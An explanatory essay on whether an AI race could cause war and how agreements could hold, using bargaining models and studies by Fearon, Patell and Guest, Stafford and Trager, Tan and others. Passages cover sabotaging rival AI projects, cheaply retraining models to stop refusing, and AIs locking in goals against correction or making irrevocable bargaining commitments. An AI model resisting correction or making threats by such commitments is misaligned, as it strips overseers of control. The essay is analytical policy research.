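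These are judgments about leaders' motives, based on wars that did happen. Estimating how often power shifts lead to war would also require counting the shifts that passed peacefully. Even leaders who see the argument for attacking may reject it. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck once said that a government that thought war inevitable would be foolish to let its enemy choose the time, but he later compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death".

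Nuclear programs are probably the closest precedent for AI. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, when neither country had nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the nuclear-armed Soviet Union in the early 1950s, although Eisenhower considered whether it might have to. Preventive attack has been easier to contemplate against rivals that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the leading rivals in AI have them.

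Preventive conflict can be economic as well as military. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, interpret the trade war that the United States began in 2018 as an attempt to forestall China's rise. In their account, the removal of trade barriers after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 made both countries richer, but it also shifted economic power toward China and gave the United States more to win from a fight over the market. Their model does not rule out other explanations of the trade war.

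### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state making an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence would provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project before it succeeds, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

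Delaney sees a significant risk of war for the reason Fearon gives. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore its treaties because nobody could punish it. If it could guarantee other countries a share of the benefits of superintelligence, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war. Delaney thinks a country that builds superintelligence alone is more likely than not to gain such an advantage.

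That estimate is exactly at the threshold in the running example. If superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of making A certain to win and otherwise leaves the odds even, A's overall chance rises from 50 to 75 percent. With d = 0.2, B is then indifferent between attacking and waiting. Anyone who thinks a decisive advantage is more than 50 percent likely should expect B to attack, provided B is patient, is risk-neutral and shares the estimate.

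Fearon himself expects the shift to be much smaller. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that reaching artificial general intelligence first would not give a country a large enough military advantage over a nuclear-armed rival to justify panic, an intense arms race or a preemptive attack.

His argument starts from the fact that nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and overwhelming American strength has not persuaded it to give them up. A country that used AI to become enormously rich would have the same difficulty with any nuclear rival.

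Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. How much each side cares about the dispute then matters at least as much as its conventional forces. In the bargaining model, this keeps Δ small when a country's vital interests are at stake, because that country can always accept more risk.

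Fearon also expects countries to find ways around any new defense. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses could not stop, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. If AI made those defenses perfect, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country instead. Better AI might still improve a first strike somewhat. Fearon thinks a planned attack for that reason is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

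Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he thinks such power is fanciful. Rendall and his co-authors reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that people asking whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

A more ordinary difficulty is that countries fight over many things besides survival. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country take territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear rival does not consider vital. His example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan, where better targeting might help the attacker. Even if its own cities were safe, a government might still fear a peace in which it expected to lose one such dispute after another. His argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that countries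 would fight a war for national survival than to doubt that they would fight over Taiwan.

### Would a rival see the shift coming?

A preventive attack has to come before the balance changes. Rendall and his co-authors think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains a theoretical possibility. This makes an early attack less likely, though it may also make leaders careless about losing control of AI. Explosive progress in a rival's AI might still change their minds.

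By then they might have little time. The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* depends on rivals recognizing a dangerous project and roughly agreeing on when it has gone too far. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. But Delaney thinks China would probably notice in time.

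Forecasts also differ on how fast the shift will be. In the 2025 collection, Karl Mueller assumes that artificial general intelligence will not arrive before the 2030s and that large economies and armies will then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. In the earlier calculation, B had reason to attack if the shift took five years but not if it took ten. Mueller's schedule would therefore make peace much easier to keep than Brundage's, but only if adoption is what changes the military balance.

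Whether governments believe in the shift may matter as much as whether it is real. In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Predd, Chessen and Smith report on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Participants who thought AGI would favor whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. The newsletter Import AI concludes from RAND's research on preventive attack that telling policymakers how powerful AI might become could help them prepare, but could also make them more likely to attack.

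### Could an attack stop it?

Even a leader who was sure a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage would need a way to prevent it. The same RAND essay argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Rendall and his co-authors are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough.

Data centers are vulnerable to conventional weapons. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But Iran was not trying to stop an AI project, and neither host country has nuclear weapons.

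The risk of escalation can outweigh a fairly good chance of success. Suppose B would get 0.5 if an attack halted A's project and nothing if A went on to gain a decisive advantage. An attack with a 40 percent chance of success is then worth 0.2 to B. If the attack also has a 10 percent chance of causing nuclear war, B should hold back if it considers such a war worse than losing 1.8 times the prize. Most governments would probably consider it much worse.

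Sabotage that stops short of war might be more useful, even if it only causes delay. Liu and Wen cite work by Schram showing that a declining power can sometimes avoid a full war by using low-level conflict to slow its rival's rise. In the earlier example, if sabotage stretched a one-year shift over ten years, waiting would be worth 0.52 to B instead of 0.24, and B would no longer want to attack. This calculation leaves out the damage from sabotage and the chance that A retaliates.

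A country that is behind may also have better options than an attack. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach artificial general intelligence first, steal or copy what they learn, and then try to put the technology to better use. Destroying the American projects would defeat that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AI built by a private company.

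In RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They think a country is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to stop a rival from getting one.

In the bargaining model, the leader might be the more dangerous side because it expects to lose its advantage. Suppose one country alone has the technology and a 90 percent chance of winning a war, but expects its rival to catch up and bring the odds back to even. Its chance of winning would fall by 0.4, well above the threshold of 0.25. It would also be attacking when its rival was least able to fight back, so it might expect the war to destroy less than a fifth of the prize, which would lower the threshold further. A rival with nuclear weapons could still make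 the attack far too destructive to be worthwhile, but one without them would have little to offer except a promise not to catch up.

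## Ways to make an agreement over AI hold

An equal split in the running example would not last if AI were about to make A certain to win a fight. A could soon get 0.8 a year by fighting, more than the 0.5 it gets from the split, so B would rather fight now for 0.4 than wait for the 0.2 it could keep later.

A remedy has to change A's future strength, its gain from breaking the deal, or what B can observe. If an arrangement kept A's chance of winning at or below 62.5 percent, A would never gain by abandoning the equal split. If a penalty lowered A's payoff from abandoning the split by at least 0.3 a year, A would have no reason to do so however strong it became. Good evidence of A's intentions could also persuade B to accept the deal. B would need to be only a little more than two-thirds sure that A would keep it, because B would get 0.5 if A did and 0.2 if A did not.

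### Promises that cost something to break

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. This strategy, which they call restraint, is meant to protect the United States, because a rival that feared for its survival might attack before the United States gained that advantage. They note that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

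A promise of restraint is not credible unless something backs it up. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost that could do so, using the political scientist Kai Quek's classification.

| Kind of cost | When a government pays it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Lost reputation after a public pledge |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad |
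| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | Assets in escrow |

They compare these in a game between two countries, which they solve algebraically. A will gain a decisive advantage unless B attacks first. A is either restrained, meaning it would gain nothing by dominating B, or aggressive, and only A knows which. For illustration, suppose that a war now has a payoff of −20 for each side, that domination has a payoff of −100 for B and 60 for an aggressive A, and that peace has a payoff of 0 for both.

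A can commit itself by accepting a penalty that applies only if it dominates B. If the penalty is 40, an aggressive A would still gain 20 by breaking its word. B would therefore attack if it thought A more than 20 percent likely to be aggressive, since a 20 percent chance of losing 100 is as bad as the war. If the penalty is 60 or more, even an aggressive A has nothing to gain, and B has no reason to attack. Both kinds of A accept the penalty because refusing it would lead to war, so B learns nothing about A's character but no longer needs to.

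Suppose A instead burns 40 of its own wealth to show good faith. The money is gone whatever A does next, so an aggressive A would still gain 60 by dominating B. The gesture also doesn't reveal whether A is aggressive or restrained. A restrained A would pay at most 20 to avoid a war that costs 20, while an aggressive A would pay up to 80, because peace also lets it dominate B later. Any amount large enough to deter an aggressive A would therefore deter a restrained one too. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

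Patell and Guest find one case in which a penalty does distinguish an aggressive government from a restrained one. An aggressive government might fear that leaving its advantage unused would let B catch up. If it feared this more than a war, it would refuse a penalty of 80 or more and fight at once, while a restrained government would accept the penalty.

### Growing gains and changing leaders

The penalty for breaking an agreement has to be at least as large as the gain from domination, and that gain could be enormous. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A financial penalty that looks huge today might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. Damage to a country's reputation is a weak penalty too. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited, and other countries could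 do little to punish a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, because a government might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling as a tyrant, but probably not enough to make a promise credible by itself.

Their other difficulty is the type-shift problem, which is that a restrained government may not stay restrained. An election can replace it, or great power can change what its leaders want. In the example, B will hold back only if it puts the chance of such a change at 20 percent or less. If that chance were 5 percent a year, B could trust A for four years but not for five.

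Patell and Guest present this as a way that even tied hands can fail. But a penalty of 60 would also deter a government that turned aggressive later, as long as it still gained 60 from domination. The penalty fails if it is too small to do that, or if new leaders want domination more than anyone expected. A change of leaders therefore weakens trust in A's character more than it weakens a large and certain penalty.

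Real rivals would also have doubts that make peace easier to keep. B might not be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that A will get one, or that A would use it for domination. If B gave each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, it would put the chance of domination at 12.5 percent, too low to justify an attack even without a penalty. Modest reassurance could then be enough, and it might need to last only until B caught up.

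The measures that the United States could adopt soon are of this modest kind. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, require Congress to approve a first strike, or give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programs. One bill from 2014 would have required consultation before combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems might do neither, so the bill might not have covered it. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI weapons could also lead others to think that such weapons are close. In the example, if B became certain that A would gain a decisive advantage and still saw a 50 percent chance that A would misuse it, the chance of domination would rise from 12.5 to 50 percent.

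### Putting assets in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise, which makes the deposit a reducible cost. In the signaling game, the deposit has to be as large as a later penalty for breaking the promise would be, but it doesn't depend on voters or allies being willing to punish the owner.

It is hard to decide when to return the assets, because A could wait until it had recovered them and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest solving this with AI chips. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it liked. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Alternatively, the third party could return the assets a fixed time after American AI reached some level of capability, which would give rivals a period of relative safety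 to negotiate or catch up.

A country with a decisive advantage might take its chips back by force, but it would have to strike the host and its main target at the same moment, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on anyone else. Choosing how much to deposit is harder. In the running example, the chips would have to be worth at least 0.3 of the prize a year, and A could make them less important by building more at home. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts.

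### Removing the option to attack

If A could not attack, B would not have to worry about A's gains or character. Patell and Guest call an arrangement that removes A's ability to attack a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States might build AI systems that cannot design devastating weapons, or that refuse to do so no matter who asks.

Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. A system that couldn't design weapons might still speed up research that led to them, and banning all such research would give up much of AI's value. Rivals would also have to confirm that every known American system had the right limits and that no secret systems existed. To rule those out, they might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States.

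Patell and Guest also discuss the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The owner would have a reason to trick such a weapon into detecting a false attack, and an enemy to trick it into missing a real one. A weapon that switches itself off when it enters a rival's territory would be easier to agree on, because it only has to detect its own location. Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks, but these stop unauthorized people from firing them, not the government that owns them.

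A further proposal would automatically disable some of a country's important assets, such as its military data centers, if sensors detected that it had struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a partly automatic penalty: if one party reported a serious violation to the United Nations Security Council, sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This allowed the Council to stop a mistaken penalty. A similar safeguard could prevent a false alarm from disabling a country's defenses, but a dominant country might use it to escape a deserved penalty. Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

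### Sharing technology with the side that is behind

A different kind of deal operates while the race is still under way. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) models a leader and a laggard who both hope to build transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the balance between them. In each period, either can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. Nobody knows how many discoveries the breakthrough will take.

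Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard resumes research, the pact ends and both go back to racing. While it lasts, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, since only one is trying out new systems.

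In Stafford and Trager's main numerical example, the pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard thinks it has a good enough chance of winning to keep racing. With a gap of three or more, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. They call this the Goldilocks effect. In the example, the winner gains 1 in every period after the breakthrough and the loser loses 4. If the loser loses only 1, the laggard accepts the pact at any gap, but the leader never finds it worthwhile to share. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal possible by giving the leader more reason to fear a race.

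The gap between the leader and the laggard matters less when ordinary AI discoveries are worth little. In that case, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up with or without an agreement. If those discoveries are worth a great deal, no deal is possible, however large or small the gap.

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out, but the laggard would fall further behind each year. Eventually it would be too weak to resume the race, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money and race while it still can. Sharing technology avoids this problem by preserving the laggard's threat to resume the race. Payment still works under some conditions, including a few where sharing fails.

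Stafford and Trager find that some pacts survive even if one side can't observe whether the other is complying. If the laggard could do research in secret, it might still decide that the cost of the research and the risk of an accident exposing it outweighed its chance of winning. If the leader could hide discoveries, it could share one on a fixed schedule instead of after each success. But an unlucky leader might have no discovery to share on time, which would look like cheating and end the pact.

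One historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a plain ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build them within a decade. The final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. President Kennedy had expected a vast increase in the number of nuclear states, but only nine exist today.

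That does not show that sharing technology was the reason. Alliances also reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. One of those studies also finds that signing the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons program.

The model leaves out the hardest part of the AI problem. It ends when one side reaches the breakthrough, after which neither side can act. Before then, the laggard can only threaten to resume research, whereas a real laggard might attack. The pact keeps the balance of power steady during the race, but the leader still gets whatever advantage comes at the end, so the pact suits rivals who could accept losing.

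### Sharing the prize

If losing were less bad, countries would have less reason to hurry. Tan calculates how much of the prize the loser would need in the "suicide region" model, where countries deploy AI even though they expect to end up worse off. In the earlier example, the prize is 30, deploying first costs 10, and there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each country would lose 100.

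Another option is a liability that the first country to deploy its AI must pay, on top of its own losses, if that AI proves unsafe. The table applies Tan's formulas to both remedies.

| Arrangement | Value of deploying first | Value of letting the rival deploy | Prize above which going first looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | −6 | −20 | 12.5 |
| Loser gets 20% of the prize | −10.8 | −15.2 | 20.8 |
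| Loser gets 40% of the prize | −15.6 | −10.4 | 62.5 |
| Liability of 200 | −46 | −20 | 62.5 |

The two countries together also break even at a prize of 62.5, counting both their losses from a catastrophe. A 40 percent share or a liability of 200 would therefore stop them from deploying too soon. The liability has to be twice one country's loss because a country deciding whether to go first would otherwise count neither loss. It ignores its rival's loss, and it would suffer its own whichever of them deployed.

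Nobody could collect such a sum after a real catastrophe. Tan proposes that developers deposit the money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. In the formula, however, developers owe the liability only if the AI is unsafe. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 40 would deter an uncertified deployment as much as a one-in-five chance of owing 200. Even a deposit of 40 is more than the whole prize of 30. Tan accepts that full liability for a global catastrophe would exceed any company's or country's means, but smaller deposits would still help.

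If the countries split the prize equally, neither would deploy first, however valuable the AI became, because the one that did would pay 10 and get no more than its rival. Tan regards some extra delay as a useful margin of safety. The countries could also share the cost of development.

Even with better verification, the competitors still need to share the benefits of AI. If inspectors confirm that a rival is years from success, the leader can slow down and work on safety. But if they report that a rival is close to success, a laggard has a reason to rush out an unsafe system before it loses everything. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a windfall clause, a promise to distribute part of the profits from advanced AI. A winner with a decisive advantage could break that promise, so the loser's share would have to be outside the winner's control before the race ended.

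### Building the compromise into an AI

One way to stop either side from changing the agreed shares later is to give control to an AI whose goals combine those of both sides. *Values handshakes*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, quotes an example by the blogger Scott Alexander in which one superintelligence wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another wants to fill it with thumbtacks. Both know that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They rewrite themselves as a single AI that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

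Alexander argues that merging the two AIs is better than dividing the universe between them. The merged AI can use each material for whatever it suits best without having to trade, and it can present a united front to any third party. Merging also prevents a shift in power, since neither original AI survives to grow stronger than the other.

The simplest way to merge two goals is to multiply each side's utility by a weight and add the results. An AI that maximizes this sum would not generally divide resources in proportion to the weights. If paperclips have a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4, every unit of matter is worth more as paperclips, so the AI would make no thumbtacks.

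Weighting each side's utility by its odds of winning can make one side worse off than racing. In Tomasik's example, suppose the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning. If the race wastes nothing, it gives them an expected 80 and the welfarists 20. An AI that weighted their utilities 80–20 would choose an outcome worth about 98 to the ecologists and only 12.5 to the welfarists, so the welfarists would refuse to build it. Weights of about 60–40 would give the ecologists roughly 89 and the welfarists 33, close to the Nash bargaining solution. The two sides should therefore bargain over outcomes first and then find the weights that produce them.

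In the forum discussion about merging AI systems mentioned earlier, one participant proposed drawing the weights at random. The two sides would agree on the chances of different weights, make one draw, and build an AI with the result. If the side that wants paperclips had a 60 percent chance of winning a war, the draw would have a 60 percent chance of producing weights that favor paperclips and a 40 percent chance of producing weights that favor thumbtacks. Each side would get the same odds as in a war, without the destruction. The loser of an ordinary draw has a reason to fight, but here both sides would already have given the new AI everything they could fight with.

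If the prize can be divided, the two sides could tell the AI to split it 60–40 instead of drawing at random, which they would prefer if they are risk-averse. A random draw is most useful for a decision that can't be divided.

### Who would check the merged AI?

The same forum participant thought enforcement would be easy for AI systems because they could inspect each other's source code. Nothing comparable is available for today's models. In November 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Two governments that built an AI together could therefore agree on its goals, watch each other train it, and still not know whether it had those goals.

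Either side might also keep a second AI in reserve, or retrain its own copy of the shared one. The rivals would need the same assurances Patell and Guest describe: that the known system behaves as agreed and that no secret one exists. They would have to hand over resources in small steps, so that neither gained a decisive advantage halfway through.

AI systems help to design their successors, so even if one system is faithful to an agreement, later ones may not be. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build any successor that lacks the same guarantee. If each generation had a 98 percent chance of preserving the agreement, the chance that it survived twenty generations would be only about 67 percent.

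Locking an AI's goals in more firmly also makes them harder to correct, and the ability to correct them is an important protection against accidents. Patell and Guest add that someone could use the same technology to make bad principles permanent. The two sides could let the AI accept changes that both approved, but if one side later gained power over the other, it might force the other to agree.

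### When AI systems make the commitments

AI systems might one day negotiate such terms themselves. DiGiovanni describes how this could work in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems. In the model, two AIs first decide how they will bargain. Each eventually commits to a program, a procedure that determines its demands and what it will do if the talks fail. They begin bargaining once each knows the other's program.

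One side's program can depend on the other side's. Alice might demand everything if she can prove that Bob would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. This is more flexible than a fixed demand, but the two may still fight, for example if Alice locks in a demand for 50 percent and Bob locks in 70 percent.

Timing matters because an early commitment can put pressure on the other side. Bob might commit to a high demand before Alice can make the commitment she wants. If he would do so only because he expects her to notice and give way, she can try to discourage him by closing the channel through which she would learn of his commitment. This is risky because Bob could do the same to her.

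An AI can also commit itself in stages. It might first promise to treat both sides impartially, or hand the negotiations to a successor with particular goals, and settle on a full program only after learning more. To convince the other side, it could publish a specification of its behavior for auditors to check, or use interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model. DiGiovanni expects AIs to bargain over the goals of a jointly trained successor, among other things.

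The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither AI has private information. DiGiovanni does not think relaxing these assumptions would change which remedies are most promising. Yet the assumptions exclude two of the main reasons bargaining fails. Even so, the AIs in the model can still lock in demands that lead to a fight. Better commitment technology would help A promise restraint, but it would also help A make a threat it could not take back.

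### Verification and diplomacy in late 2026

Governments are far from being able to enforce most of these schemes. In February 2026, Patell and Guest described the technology for verifying claims about AI systems as relatively undeveloped. One proposal would build devices into AI hardware to limit what the chips can do, but its developers estimated in 2025 that this might take several years.

The United States and China have made a start on AI diplomacy. Their September 2026 summit in Washington led to plans for a dialogue that November and an agreement to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The American name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", sounds more ambitious than the agreement is, since both governments promise only to exchange views on risks and benefits.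 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and China's statement calls the talks an AI dialogue.

The U.S.-China AI talks due in November had not taken place by November 17. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, but that neither government had said publicly who would staff a channel for these warnings or what would follow one. Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not show either country how strong the other was or limit what either could build.

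Britain has proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which it hopes to reach while it leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims for it. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from people who would misuse it. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

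The compact would mainly change what governments and the public can observe. Independent checks could make it easier to issue the safety certificates that Tan's deposits require, and a government that thought racing was safe could learn otherwise from incident reports. But the announcement doesn't limit any country's lead, penalize breaking the agreement or give countries that fall behind a share of the benefits. A government that feared a rival's decisive advantage would know more about the danger but still have almost as much reason to act on it as before.

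## Divided leaderships, third parties and AI systems as bargainers

The Manchester Compact would be an agreement between governments, and the bargaining model treats each government as a single decision-maker that weighs all its country's possible gains and losses. In practice, individual people make these decisions. A president or chief executive who would enjoy much of the benefit of winning a race, while others bore most of the damage, may turn down a deal that would be good for the country or company.

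### Leaders who gain more than they risk

Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, measure this problem with a ratio they call political bias, which is a leader's share of the country's gains from a war divided by the leader's share of its losses. A leader who would get 3 percent of the gains and bear 1 percent of the losses has a bias of 3, and an unbiased leader has a bias of 1.

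In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. The war costs each country 10, and the loser also gives the winner 40. Each country's expected gain is therefore 20 and its expected loss is 30. An unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. A leader with a bias of 3 weighs gains three times as heavily as losses, and so values the war at 3 × 20 − 30 = 30 and wants to fight.

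The leader who wants to fight also values a payment from the other country at three times its amount, so a payment of 10 is just enough to buy peace. The table applies their formulas to other pairs of leaders, assuming both countries know the odds and would keep any agreement.

| First leader's bias | Second leader's bias | Most the first would pay for peace | Least the second would accept | Outcome |
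|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | Peace without payment |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 5 | Peace with payment |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 | Peace, but only just |
| 1.2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | War |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 | War |

Two unbiased leaders can always find a deal in this model. Jackson and Morelli suggest that this may help explain why democracies rarely fight each other, if voters and legislatures keep their leaders' biases small. A leader who would lose office after a defeat may even have a bias below 1.

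Citizens can also benefit from a biased leader. If one country in the example chooses a leader with a bias of 3 and the other chooses an unbiased one, the first collects 10 without fighting. The strategy is risky because the stakes may change. If the winner would take 60 instead of 40, the biased leader would demand almost 17 but the other country would still give up only 10, so they would go to war. A company's board takes a similar risk if it appoints an aggressive chief executive to get better terms from a rival.

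### Fighting to stay in power

A leader may also want a war because winning would help them stay in office. Powell models a state, A, with two factions, and the ruling faction decides whether to fight. Whichever faction rules afterward must give the other a fixed share of A's resources to prevent a coup. If A loses the war, both factions get nothing.

Suppose the odds are even and fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, as in the running example. The faction out of power gets 10 percent of A's resources. The ruling faction has a 50 percent chance of staying in power if A makes peace, and a 90 percent chance if A fights and wins. If the countries split the prize equally, the ruling faction expects half of A's 0.5, or 0.25. If A fights and wins, the faction expects 82 percent of what A holds (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.82, or about 0.33, to the faction, compared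 with 0.25 from peace.

The ruling faction would prefer peace only if A got at least 0.656 of the prize, but B will concede no more than 0.6. A and B therefore fight, even though war is worth only 0.4 to A as a whole. If the faction out of power got 30 percent instead of 10, losing office would matter less to the ruling faction, which would accept any deal that gave A at least 0.53. The other faction could also prevent the war by credibly promising to treat the ruling faction generously if it lost power, but Powell argues that nothing would bind the other faction to that promise once it was in charge.

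A chief executive who would lose the top job in a merger faces much the same choice. Companies can solve this problem more easily than governments, because courts will enforce severance contracts.

### Do private incentives change decisions?

There is good evidence that politicians respond to their own stakes in a war. In *No Kin in the Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller compared members of the US Congress with draft-age sons to those with draft-age daughters during the twentieth-century wars fought with conscripts. Having a draft-age son made legislators 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription. Their support recovered once the son was too old to be drafted.

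The case that AI executives and investors have a similar bias rests more on how companies pay and protect them than on measurements like these. Stock options let executives share in a company's gains but not its losses. Investors can usually lose no more than they put in. Suppose racing would earn a company's investors 5 on average, before counting accidents, but carries a 10 percent chance of an accident that wipes out their investment of 30 and costs everyone else 200. On average, the investors still gain 2 and everyone else loses 20.

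Executives would also die in an accident that killed everyone, so their bias would come from their larger share of the gains. By contrast, an investor with equal stakes in two rival companies gains little when one takes business from the other and loses money when they waste resources fighting, so the investor would want the companies to settle. A settlement could still leave the public exposed to accidents.

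A government could correct some of this by making companies liable for more of the harm they cause. Yet its own leaders may want the prestige of winning a race, or an enemy to blame for problems at home.

### Three parties and no stable division

Even unbiased leaders may be unable to reach a stable agreement when there are more than two of them. The economist Debraj Ray (2010), in *Multiple Threats to Peace*, shows that a society can have full information and binding agreements and still be unable to prevent conflict. For each possible fight, there is a deal that everyone would prefer, but there may be no single deal that prevents them all.

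This can happen in a contest between three equally strong parties, A, B and C. Any two can ally against the third, with a 90 percent chance of winning, and fighting destroys a fifth of the prize. An alliance can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the prize, and the party it attacks can expect 0.08.

If the three split the prize equally, any two of them together hold about 0.67 and would gain by attacking the third. If A and B threaten C, C can offer to keep only 0.2 and let them have 0.4 each, which all three prefer to the fight. But A and C would then hold only 0.6 together, so they would gain by attacking B.

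No division of the shares prevents every attack. That would require each of the three possible pairs to hold at least 0.72, for a total of at least 2.16. But each party belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' holdings always add up to exactly 2, and at least one pair always has a reason to fight. Ray uses the same kind of reasoning for societies with many groups.

Jackson and Morelli also consider three equal countries, and find that the reason to form alliances depends on how strongly extra resources improve the odds of winning. The table shows this for the case where fighting destroys a fifth of the prize.

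| An alliance's chance of beating the third party | What the alliance expects | Is any division stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the extra resources don't help) | 0.40 | Yes |
| 67% (in proportion to resources) | 0.53 | Yes |
| 90% | 0.72 | No |
| 100% (the richer side always wins) | 0.80 | No |

No division is stable once the alliance's chance of winning passes about 83 percent. A race in which a small lead decides the outcome is therefore especially hard for three parties to settle.

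The allies must also trust each other to share what they win. If A and B expected to fight over the prize after defeating C, and to destroy another fifth of it, their alliance would be worth only 0.72 × 0.8 ≈ 0.58, less than the 0.67 they hold under an equal split, so the split would last. Distrust between two parties can therefore protect the third. Ray conjectures that a related complication, in which the side under attack breaks up into smaller groups, would not fundamentally change his results.

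### Companies within states

In Ray's own model, any group can fight the rest of society. A small group is less likely to win than a large one, but its members have more to gain per person, so they fight harder. In an earlier version, *Remarks on the Initiation of Costly Conflict* (2009), Ray considers a case where the cost of effort rises with the square of effort and fighting destroys none of the prize. Any group with less than a quarter of the population then prefers fighting to a share of the prize proportional to its size. A group with 10 percent of the population, for example, has a 25 percent chance of winning and can expect about 16 percent of the prize, net of the cost of its effort. Ten such groups would together demand more than one and a half times the prize.

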